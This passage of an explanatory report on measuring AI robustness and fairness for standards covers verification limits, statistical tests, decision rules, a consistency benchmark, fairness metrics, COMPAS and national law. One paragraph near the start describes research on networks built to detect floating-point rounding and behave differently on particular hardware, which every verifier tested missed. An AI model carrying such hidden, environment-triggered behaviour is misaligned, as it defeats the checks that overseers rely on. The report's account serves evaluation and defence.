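Even a correct proof usually applies to only one input. In ISO/IEC's example, a network correctly labels a photograph as a car, and a proof shows that it gives the same label when the picture is rotated by up to five degrees. The proof doesn't cover any other photograph. A developer can attempt proofs for 1,000 photographs and report the share that succeed, but that share again depends on which photographs are sampled. Global properties hold for all possible inputs, but ISO/IEC describes them as harder to specify. They suit systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input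 has a clear physical meaning.

Stability is also different from correctness, because a network that labels everything as a car is perfectly stable. The inputs within ε also may not be the ones that matter in practice. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left hardly changes how it looks, but it can change many pixel values by far more than 2. Part 2 requires users to define the set of inputs and outputs for a stability criterion, and its clauses on stability don't give a value of ε.

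Szász and colleagues point out that a proof normally treats the network as an exact mathematical function, while a computer runs an approximation of it. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change a result. In one standard number format, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. They built networks that detect such differences and behave differently on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested missed this.

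The attack needs a malicious developer who knows where the network will run. For an honestly built network, rounding probably matters only for inputs very close to the boundary between two classes. Under Part 3, organisations should use statistical methods to check that the network still meets its thresholds if deployment changes the arithmetic or the software. A test on the actual machine would probably catch a network that flips most of its answers there, even though the proof missed it.

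Network size is the other main limit. ISO/IEC wrote in 2023 that formal methods could have trouble scaling but were still applicable to all types of neural network. It also called self-attention layers the hardest part of a transformer to verify, and these layers are central to the transformers behind today's language models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a contest in which 13 verifiers attempted up to 3,618 problems. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but those in the benchmark for transformers that classify images had only about 70,000. A language model with ten billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is more than 70 times the size of the largest network in the contest.

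The competition awarded ten points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. In earlier years, the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. For 2026, they required counterexamples to lie exactly within the permitted inputs and fixed the software version for checking them. SobolBox's developer described some of that entrant's "proved" results as high-confidence but unsound, because they rested on sampling. A standard that accepts proofs as evidence would need to specify which tools are acceptable.

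### Four kinds of statistical measure

Most measures in the draft of part 3 need only a network's inputs and outputs, so they work on networks of any size.

**Performance drop.** The tester runs the same performance test under normal and changed conditions and subtracts one result from the other. The changed data might contain electrical interference for a heart monitor or unfamiliar accents for a speech recogniser. This method is useful when nobody can describe the change precisely. For example, a tester with enough recordings of Austrians and correct transcripts can measure the drop for Austrian German without having to define how it differs from other German.

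**Share of failed tests.** When the tester can describe the change, software can apply it to many inputs and count how often the network responds wrongly. ISO/IEC takes its examples from CheckList, a method for testing language software. To imitate typing errors, the tester swaps neighbouring letters and checks whether the output changes. To test a program that judges whether a review is favourable, the tester adds a positive phrase and checks that the program doesn't rate the review as noticeably less favourable. Such tests don't require correct answers, because the tester compares the network's outputs before and after the change. This saves work, but a network that is consistently wrong can pass.

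One measure of robustness is the probability of violation, which is the chance that a random perturbation breaks the property being tested. If the true probability is one in a million, a tester using ordinary sampling needs about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Multi-level splitting reduces the number of trials by approaching the failure in stages. For example, one perturbation in ten might bring the network some way towards a wrong answer, one in ten of those might bring it further, and so on. Six such stages give a probability of one in a million, and each needs a manageable number of trials. The estimate still depends on which perturbations the tester treats as likely.

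Some methods give a score with no natural pass mark. One estimates the smallest input change that would alter a network's decision. Another measures how curved the network's set of outputs is, on the theory that networks with simpler output shapes are more robust. ISO/IEC advises using these scores only to compare networks.

The draft also mentions measures of a network's confidence and suggests that consistently high confidence indicates robustness. Such measures have a problem with construct validity, since a network can be confident when it is wrong. An overconfident speech recogniser would score well even if its transcript of a recording were completely wrong.

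None of these methods has a preset numerical threshold. The organisation must set one before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the specific use and existing good practice, and must justify its choice in writing. This is another developer-declared threshold, and it has a loophole because an organisation that sets no threshold at the start of a project can set one during development, after measuring baseline performance. The draft also doesn't require anyone to publish the justification.

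The draft's other requirements are fairly demanding. Testers must examine each perturbation separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. Ten relevant perturbations make 45 possible pairs, so the amount of testing depends heavily on which combinations count as "meaningful". Once the system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and test against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is higher. If the network keeps learning, the organisation must test it on both old and new data.

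### A six-point drop against a five-point limit

Suppose a company sells a German voice-command system and has declared a permitted drop of 5 percentage points. A laboratory plays the system 1,000 recordings from quiet rooms and 1,000 different recordings with background noise. The system gets 94% of the quiet recordings right and 88% of the noisy ones, so the measured drop is 6 points.

A different 2,000 recordings would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error, which is the typical size of this random variation, is

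√(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0127

or about 1.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 3.5 to 8.5 points. The permitted drop of 5 lies inside it.

Under the draft, a system counts as robust if its measured drop is below the threshold. On a literal reading, this system fails, because its measured drop is 6 points and the threshold is 5. But the clause doesn't mention uncertainty. With this many recordings, a system with a true drop of 4.9 or 5.1 points would get the wrong result almost half the time. The laboratory could reasonably adopt a different decision rule, and whether this system passes would depend on the rule it chose.

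| Decision rule | Verdict on a 6-point drop | Largest measured drop that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The measured drop must be below 5 points | Fail | Just under 5 |
| The whole 95% interval must be below 5 points | Fail | About 2.7 |
| The system fails only if the whole interval is above 5 points | Pass | About 7.5 |

The last column assumes that accuracy on the quiet recordings stays at 94%. Any measured drop between roughly 3 and 7.5 points would fail under the second rule and pass under the third. The second rule protects the buyer and the third protects the company, so choosing between them means deciding who bears the risk of a small sample.

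The laboratory would need about 6,200 recordings in each condition to narrow the interval to between 5 and 7 points. It could also use each recording twice, once clean and once with noise added. If 70 of 1,000 commands went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right, the drop would again be 6 points, with an interval from 4.3 to 7.7. Even in the most favourable case, where 60 went from right to wrong and none improved, the interval would run from 4.5 to 7.5.

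The 2021 overview handles this better because it lists an appropriate statistical test among the four things a statistical assessment needs, but as a Technical Report it can't require one. The draft of part 3 can contain requirements, but it mentions a hypothesis test only in an example about the probability of violation. Adding one sentence that requires organisations to declare a decision rule and a sample size along with the threshold would probably be enough.

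Reporting a 6-point drop in accuracy also hides that the system's error rate doubled, from 6% to 12%. A user in a noisy kitchen would probably care more about the doubling.

### The wording of the AI Act

EU law doesn't set a numerical threshold for robustness. The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The article suggests backup and fail-safe plans for this. It also covers deliberate attacks, and systems whose outputs influence their own later training.

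Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring appropriate levels, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the providers' duties apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The European standard meant to supply the technical detail is late.

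"Appropriate" is a reasonable word for a law that covers both hiring software and medical devices. But neither a company with a 6-point drop nor a regulator can tell from the article whether the company complies.

### From classifiers to general-purpose models

Many of these methods assume that a system chooses from a fixed list of outputs and that its inputs can change by small, measurable amounts. Chatbots fit neither assumption. Adding "not" to a request is a tiny edit that should often change the answer, while rewriting the whole request may leave the right answer the same. Two replies can share hardly any words and both be correct. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time, which means a chatbot can fail the formal stability property even when ε is zero.

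Statistical measures carry over better, as long as the tester has tasks with checkable answers and variations that shouldn't make the tasks harder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind built at Google. It contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, word order or visual details. The variants test the same skill but may have different answers. A family stayed in the test only if at least three of four people solved the original.

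Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt to 18 models six times. The strictest score is the probability that a model gets all four prompts in a family right on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers. Even rare mistakes lower this score sharply. A model that answers three prompts correctly every time and the fourth correctly five times out of six gets 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%. But only five of the 15 ways to choose four attempts from six exclude the mistake, so the family's score is one third.

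The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at the same prompt, all right | All 16 attempts in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
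| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

For the strongest models, repeating the same prompt lowers the score only a little, and most of the fall comes from requiring success on all four versions. Some fall is inevitable because four prompts give a model more chances to fail, but it is larger because failures on related prompts are almost independent. For Gemini 4 Carbon, full independence would give a family score of 77.4%, close to the actual 80.5%. If a model either had a skill or lacked it, it would tend to pass or fail a whole family together, and the last two columns would be close.

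The performance-drop method can miss inconsistency across versions of the same task. For each of the 12 best models, scores on the originals and the variants differed by at most 4.5 points when the model had to answer each prompt correctly four times out of four. If a tester treated the originals as normal inputs and the variants as perturbed ones, all 12 models would stay within a permitted drop of 5 points. The average barely changes because a failure on a variant in one family is offset by an original that the model was already failing in another. A standard for general-purpose models should therefore probably measure consistency across versions of the same task as well as average performance.

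The percentages don't estimate how often these models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a calibration group had got wrong. However, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after they had finished collecting prompts. Some variants may also be harder than they look. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three prompts together produced 11 wrong answers. People aren't perfectly consistent either. On the final set of originals, human testers without tools got 90.8% right on one attempt, and nobody measured how they would do over 16 attempts.

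A standard based on this kind of test would also have to specify settings such as how much a model reasons before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on whole families with little reasoning and 67.6% with the maximum, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same either way. The standard would need a rule for scoring refusals too. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures. Without refusals and a few answers cut off by length limits, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

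### Agents

Agents are harder to test because they use tools and take many steps before anyone sees a result. *Humanity's First Exam* covers only single exchanges without tools. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rabanser and others, which found that consistency and robustness to perturbations had improved more slowly than accuracy on several benchmarks for agents. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each step is 99% reliable and any mistake ruins the result, an agent will complete a 50-step task only about 60% of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can succeed more often.

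The closest thing to a test for agents in ISO/IEC 24029 is reachability, which is whether a system acting over many steps can end up in a particular set of states, such as a collision. Part 3 recommends statistical tests of reachability only when the range of possible outputs is small enough and the tester can try enough sequences to cover it. An agent that can write any email or run any command doesn't meet that condition. ISO/IEC also warns that testers can miss sequences that lead to a bad state, and that the likelihood of this is hard to estimate.

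A laboratory could still give an agent a fixed set of tasks, change the layout of a website or make a tool return an error, and measure the drop in completed tasks. The main obstacle would be running enough trials, since each might take hours. With 100 tasks in each condition instead of 1,000, a fall in the completion rate from 94% to 88% would have a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 14 points.

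## Measuring fairness

A fairness test usually compares how often a system is right and wrong about two groups of people. Testers can make this comparison in several reasonable ways, but for most real systems the groups can't come out equal on all of them. The same system can therefore be fair by one metric and unfair by another, even if every tester counts correctly.

### Four metrics and one hiring system

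Suppose a company uses software to choose which job applicants to interview. An applicant is either qualified or not, and the software either selects or rejects her, so there are four possible results. Selecting a qualified person is a true positive and rejecting one is a false negative. Selecting an unqualified person is a false positive and rejecting one is a true negative. A table of the number of applicants with each result is called a confusion matrix.

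Testers calculate three rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants the software selects. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants it selects. The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

Four common fairness metrics require some of these rates, or the selection rate, to be equal across groups. In the formulas below, *Y* = 1 means an applicant is qualified, *Ŷ* = 1 means the software selects her, and *G* is her group.

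- Demographic parity means equal selection rates: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = b).
- Equal opportunity means equal TPR: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = b).
- Equalised odds means equal TPR and equal FPR: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = y, *G* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = y, *G* = b), both for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Predictive parity means equal PPV: P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = a) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = b).

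Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 500 in group A and 200 in group B are qualified. The software selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified and rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 400 | 760 |
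| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The software passes equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails equalised odds and demographic parity. The company could truthfully advertise the first two results. An applicant from group B could also truthfully complain that people in group A are two and a half times as likely to get an interview, and that unqualified people in A are four times as likely to get one as unqualified people in B.

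The company can fix either failure, but it has to give up something else. To give unqualified people in B the same 20% chance, the software would have to select 160 of them instead of 40, and then only half of its selections from B would be qualified. Equalizing selection rates would require giving up more. Selecting 500 people from B means selecting at least 300 who are unqualified, because B has only 200 qualified applicants. The company could instead cut A's interviews to 200, but it would then reject at least 300 of A's 500 qualified applicants.

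Real employers rarely have all the numbers in this table. They can measure selection rates directly and estimate PPV once they see how their hires perform. They never see rejected applicants at work, so measuring TPR and FPR requires a separate test in which experts judge a sample of applicants without knowing what the software decided. Demographic parity is the only one of the four metrics that doesn't depend on a judgment of who is "qualified". If managers have underrated people from group B for years, a test that treats their ratings as correct will miss the problem.

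### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the example. Let *p* be a group's base rate, which here is the share of its applicants who are qualified, and let *N* be the number of applicants. The number of true positives is then TPR × *pN*. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Dividing the number of false positives by the number of unqualified people, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives

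FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only *p*/(1 − *p*) can differ, so their false positive rates must differ if their base rates do. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) derived this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

One exception is when base rates are equal. Another is a system with no false positives, since PPV is then 100% and FPR is zero in both groups. Such a system may still miss qualified people, as long as it misses the same share of them in each group. The formula also allows absurd systems that never select a qualified person.

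*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016), proves a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The first of its three conditions is that scores match actual rates in every group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out positive. The second is that people who turn out positive have the same average score in every group, and the third is that people who turn out negative do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one of these exceptions approximately holds.

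Demographic parity also conflicts with the others. A group's selection rate equals *p* × TPR / PPV, so if TPR and PPV are the same in both groups, selection rates are proportional to base rates. If a system satisfies equalised odds and the base rates differ, its selection rates can be equal only if TPR equals FPR, which means a qualified applicant is no more likely to be selected than an unqualified one.

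Fairness can still be standardised, because these results rule out only exact equality and a real standard would allow some margin. Suppose the standard permits a gap of 5 percentage points in FPR, and the software has a TPR and a PPV of 80% in both groups. If half of group A is qualified, the software stays within the margin until group B's base rate falls below about 43%. The conflict is minor when base rates are close but becomes serious as they move further apart.

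### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case of this conflict concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias* (Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the tool's scores with arrest records from the following two years in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The table uses ProPublica's published counts, with medium and high scores grouped as "higher risk".

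| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not rearrested (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk (PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica stressed the third row, which shows that a Black defendant who was not rearrested was almost twice as likely as a white one to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied with *COMPAS Risk Scales*, by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan (2016), which argued that the tool satisfied predictive parity. In each group, about six in ten of the people labelled higher risk were rearrested.

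Both sides reported correct figures but used different metrics. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the tool could not have satisfied both metrics unless it made no false positives. The difference in base rates explains only part of the gap in false positive rates. With equal PPV and equal TPR, it would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.63 times the rate for white defendants, but the actual ratio was 1.91. The tool flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were rearrested but only 52% of the white ones, which widened the gap, while its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrowed it.

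The data also have a problem of construct validity, because they record who was arrested, while the courts want to know who committed another crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the measured base rate for Black defendants is too high, and every figure in the table that depends on it is wrong to some extent. A standard for such tools would have to specify how to determine who reoffended before it specified a fairness metric.

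The errors also harm different people in the two cases. A false positive from COMPAS can lead to someone losing their freedom. In the hiring example, a false positive gives an unqualified person an interview, and the harm comes from false negatives, which deny interviews to qualified people. This difference is a good reason not to write a single fairness metric into a standard for all uses of AI.

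### What the fairness standards require

The oldest of the main documents is ISO/IEC's Technical Report 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021). It defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats some people, groups or objects compared with others. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 types of bias in the report. They range from human habits of thought to engineering decisions, such as dividing heights into "tall", "average" and "short" at points that put most women in one category and most men in another.

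TR 24027 gives formulas for equalised odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality (equal false positive rates). It has no clause on predictive parity, the basis of the COMPAS defence, but its advice on testing suggests comparing precision across groups, which amounts to the same thing. The report suggests that organisations choose their groups and metrics before testing and fix an allowable difference, or "delta". A system counts as fair enough if the groups' results are within a "sufficiently small delta", but the user decides how small that is.

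The report also warns against testing one characteristic at a time. Suppose a system selects 30% of Black women, 50% of Black men, 50% of white women and 30% of white men, and the four groups are the same size. Its selection rate is 40% for women, men, Black people and white people, so it passes demographic parity for sex and for race, even though a Black woman is much less likely to be selected than a Black man.

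Small groups make a delta hard to apply. In the hiring example, the TPR is calculated from 500 qualified people in A and 200 in B, so the 95% interval around the difference is about 6.6 points either way. If the true rates are equal and the delta is 5 points, the software will fail by chance more than one time in eight. For a subgroup with 20 qualified people, the interval would be about 18 points either way. A fairness requirement therefore needs a decision rule at least as much as a robustness requirement does, and TR 24027 doesn't provide one.

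Binding language first appears in TS 12791, a Technical Specification. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), states that an organisation "shall" set tolerances for functional correctness (roughly, how often the system gives the right result) before it evaluates a system. The organisation must justify its criteria, make them testable, and express them in numbers where they concern the system's outputs. The test data must be representative, and if correctness differs between groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference.

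An auditor could check these obligations, but functional correctness is a weak choice of measure. The hiring software gives the right result for 80% of applicants in group A and 92% in group B, because it correctly rejects so many people in B. A company that reported only accuracy would seem to be treating B better. For selection rates, the draft only requires the organisation to consider how positive and negative outcomes are distributed, and only where it has already identified a risk of bias.

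IEEE 7003, published in January 2025, is a process standard. Organisations that follow it keep a "bias profile", a record of their decisions about bias throughout the system's life. They identify who the system affects, assess whether the data represent those people, and consider what could go wrong. They also check whether the system or its surroundings have drifted since the last evaluation. Each organisation chooses its metric and limit through this process, so two companies can both follow the standard and end up with different ones.

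The European draft prEN 18283 may be more specific. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, says the draft will define "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias in data and algorithm design. The published scope doesn't name a metric or a limit. It includes bias that the provider and deployer don't want "according to their specification of the AI system", which suggests that companies will keep a lot of say over what counts as a problem. This is worrying if a company writes a careless specification, although discrimination law will apply to the company regardless of its specification.

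The draft was still unfinished in mid-2026. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) gave 15 June as the target for sending it to the European Commission, before the enquiry stage. In March, the committee circulated a working draft for five weeks of comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. DIN lists a draft edition dated November 2026, but that may be a planned date.

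| Document | Status | Fixes one metric? | Fixes a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Technical Report, published 2021 | No, it describes several | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Technical Specification, published 2024 | No, though it emphasises correctness | No, the organisation sets it |
| IEEE 7003 | Standard, published 2025 | No | No |
| prEN 18283 | European draft | None in its published scope | None in its published scope |

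Leaving the limit open probably makes a document easier to adopt in different countries, because they don't agree on what the limit should be. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, adopted TS 12791 in November 2024 under the title *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). Singapore adopted TR 24027 as a national reference in 2026 under the title *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026). Neither adoption required a change to discrimination law.

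### Why the limit differs by country

The best-known numerical threshold is the four-fifths rule in the United States, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. In the hiring example the ratio is 20/50, or 40%, which is well below the threshold. The employer can still defend the selection method by showing that it is related to the job.

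The rule is popular because an employer needs to know only each applicant's group and result, not who was qualified. New York City's law on bias audits uses the same kind of ratio. However, the rule gives odd results at the extremes. If a test passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 92% and the test satisfies the rule, even though people in the second group are five times as likely to fail. Selection rates of 50% and 40% give the same ratio as rates of 5% and 4%. The Guidelines allow for statistical significance and small numbers, so the 80% figure was not meant to decide every case.

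The rule is now losing official support. It is part of disparate-impact law, which covers practices that look neutral but harm one group more, whatever the employer intended. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines' approach is unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) quotes the office as calling the approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". In the office's view, disparate-impact liability should cover only practices that show a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

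Other agencies have followed. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, although the law firm expects little practical effect on private employers. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate impact cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on discrimination at work, plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines, and the plan had reached the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027.

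None of this repeals the Civil Rights Act, which contains its own disparate-impact provisions, as former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows points out. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the Act's basic test for any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, also works for AI. Courts could still use the four-fifths ratio as a rough guide after the agencies drop it. A disparate-impact case was on its way to the Supreme Court in October, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*, and the Court may change more than the agencies can. A standard that had copied the 80% figure in 2024 would now contain a number that the US government calls unconstitutional.

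EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, but no equivalent number. Mittelstadt's guide for Europe's equality bodies, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2024), lists phrases that EU judges have used for an unlawful gap, such as "considerably more", "far more" and "almost exclusively women". He considers it "difficult if not impossible" to turn them into numerical thresholds. Judges decide case by case, so nobody can know in advance exactly how large a gap is unlawful. A large enough statistical gap can shift the burden of proof to the employer, who can justify the gap by showing that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

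Legally protected groups also differ between jurisdictions. US federal law on age discrimination at work protects people aged 40 and over, while EU law covers all ages. If hiring software rejects 25-year-olds more often than 45-year-olds, a tester may have to report it in the EU but can ignore it under US federal law. India's constitution prohibits discrimination by caste, a category that hardly appears in Western test data. A standard can require testers to compare "legally protected groups", but they would then have to compare different groups in different jurisdictions.

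Testers also need to know who belongs to which group, and European data protection law restricts the use of data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias. Group data used to be easier to get in the United States because large employers had to report the make-up of their workforce. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end those reports, and in December it voted to do so, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Employers can still collect the data but have less reason to.

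Without group data, a tester can guess each person's group from names or postcodes, but this tends to understate the gap between groups. Suppose the tester in the hiring example assigns 10% of each group to the other, and the mistakes are unrelated to who gets selected. The measured selection rates become 47% and 23% instead of 50% and 20%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. If only 70% of the guesses are right, it shrinks to 12 points.

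### Leaving the metric and the limit to law

Since the limits differ so much, perhaps a standard should specify only how to test and leave the metric and limit to each country's law. Choosing between equal opportunity and predictive parity means choosing who bears which errors, and statistics can't settle that. Legislatures and courts have the authority to make that choice, but a committee of technical experts does not. A common method would also let laboratories in Seoul and Berlin produce comparable numbers, even if their courts judged the numbers differently.

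Standards bodies seem to be moving this way. Mittelstadt expects the European standards to supply methods for measuring bias but not to say which biases are illegal or unethical, partly because people have long doubted the democratic legitimacy of standards bodies. DIN's (2024) draft specification for financial services sets out a process for choosing fairness metrics, on the grounds that people's ideas of fairness vary with the situation.

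Leaving the choice of metric to the law is a problem because the law often doesn't make one. For decades, EU judges have avoided setting a numerical standard, and US agencies are withdrawing theirs. In practice, the developer chooses, and the developer of the hiring software above would naturally report its two passes and leave out its two failures. A committee that declines to choose a metric because it lacks authority may therefore be leaving the choice to developers, who have even less authority.

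But a standard can prevent this without choosing a metric. It could require the developer to publish the confusion matrix for each group, along with the sample sizes and an explanation of how the developer determined the right answers. Anyone could then calculate all four metrics from the four counts in each matrix, and a court or buyer could apply whichever metric it prefers. Something similar happened with COMPAS. After ProPublica published the data, Northpointe, Chouldechova and many others could check the claims and identify the source of the disagreement.

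A second objection is that the method isn't neutral either. Somebody has to decide who counts as qualified, which groups to compare, and whether to include people who never saw the job advert. These decisions can change the result as much as the choice of metric can. This is true of any standard, and it is a reason to make developers state their decisions and to write narrow standards, in which a committee can settle more of the decisions openly.

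The most practical objection is that companies may refuse to publish. A claimant's lawyer could use a published confusion matrix with a large gap as evidence, so few companies might adopt a voluntary standard that requires one. Confidential reporting to a regulator would reduce the problem, but buyers and applicants would not see the results. Publishing counts for very small groups could also reveal information about individuals.

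The argument seems right about the limit but only partly right about the metric. A worldwide limit would conflict with some country's law almost immediately, and the four-fifths rule shows how quickly even a national limit can lose support. But a standard that leaves the metric completely open gives up most of the benefit of measuring. Requiring all the counts would keep results comparable without forcing any country to accept another's idea of fairness.

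### Language models

The metrics above require decisions that can be counted, and most also require correct answers to compare them with. Chatbot tasks such as drafting a reference letter or explaining a diagnosis have neither. TS 12791 covers only classification (sorting things into categories) and regression (predicting numbers), so it doesn't apply to most of what chatbots do.

One way around this is to have the model make a decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had language models screen job applicants, and varied the applicants' apparent race and sex. In simple tests, telling the models to avoid bias removed the differences. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview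 rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

Because the tester gives both groups equivalent CVs, their base rates are equal by construction, and the conflict between the metrics disappears. The tester also doesn't need to know who is qualified. But the test detects only the model's reaction to signals of race and sex. If no CV in the test contains a career break, the test would miss a model that marks down career breaks, which mostly hurts mothers. The models were from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the 12% may not hold for current ones. The finding about bare test prompts matters more for standards, because it means a system can pass in the laboratory when the prompt there is unusually simple. A fairness test therefore needs a domain of use as much as a robustness test does.

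Testers can measure fairness in open-ended replies by changing the user's name and comparing the results. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2025), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, used this method, with a second language model judging whether the differences reflected harmful stereotypes. That model found such stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for older models on some kinds of task. Its judgments matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the figures for race are less reliable.

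Even a rate of 0.1% means a thousand stereotyped replies in every million. To verify that rate, a tester would need 2,995 comparisons without a failure, as with the label reader, and would need them for each pair of groups and each kind of task.

Models should sometimes treat groups differently. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo used 16,000 questions to test whether models distinguish between groups when they should. For example, compulsory military registration in the United States applies only to men, so a model that ignores sex will answer a question about it wrongly. They tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias can make such mistakes more common. A standard that rewarded identical answers for everyone would encourage these mistakes.

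Some of the questions have factual answers, such as those about military registration, while others depend on values, such as whether an insult is worse when someone aims it at one group than at another. Committees from different countries could agree fairly easily on a test of the factual questions. To test the others, they would first have to agree on the answers, and the result would measure how closely a model's answers match the committees' values.

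ETUC reported in February 2026 that SC 42 had approved a project on evaluating language models, ISO/IEC 26200, which is planned to include test methods and strategies for reducing bias in fields from health care to public services. That is a very broad scope for one document. A proposed specification on bias in AI that healthcare organisations buy and use, ISO/IEC TS 26312, was then at the ballot stage. It is more likely to produce meaningful measurements, because a hospital can often find out later whether the system was right about a patient.

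## Measuring transparency

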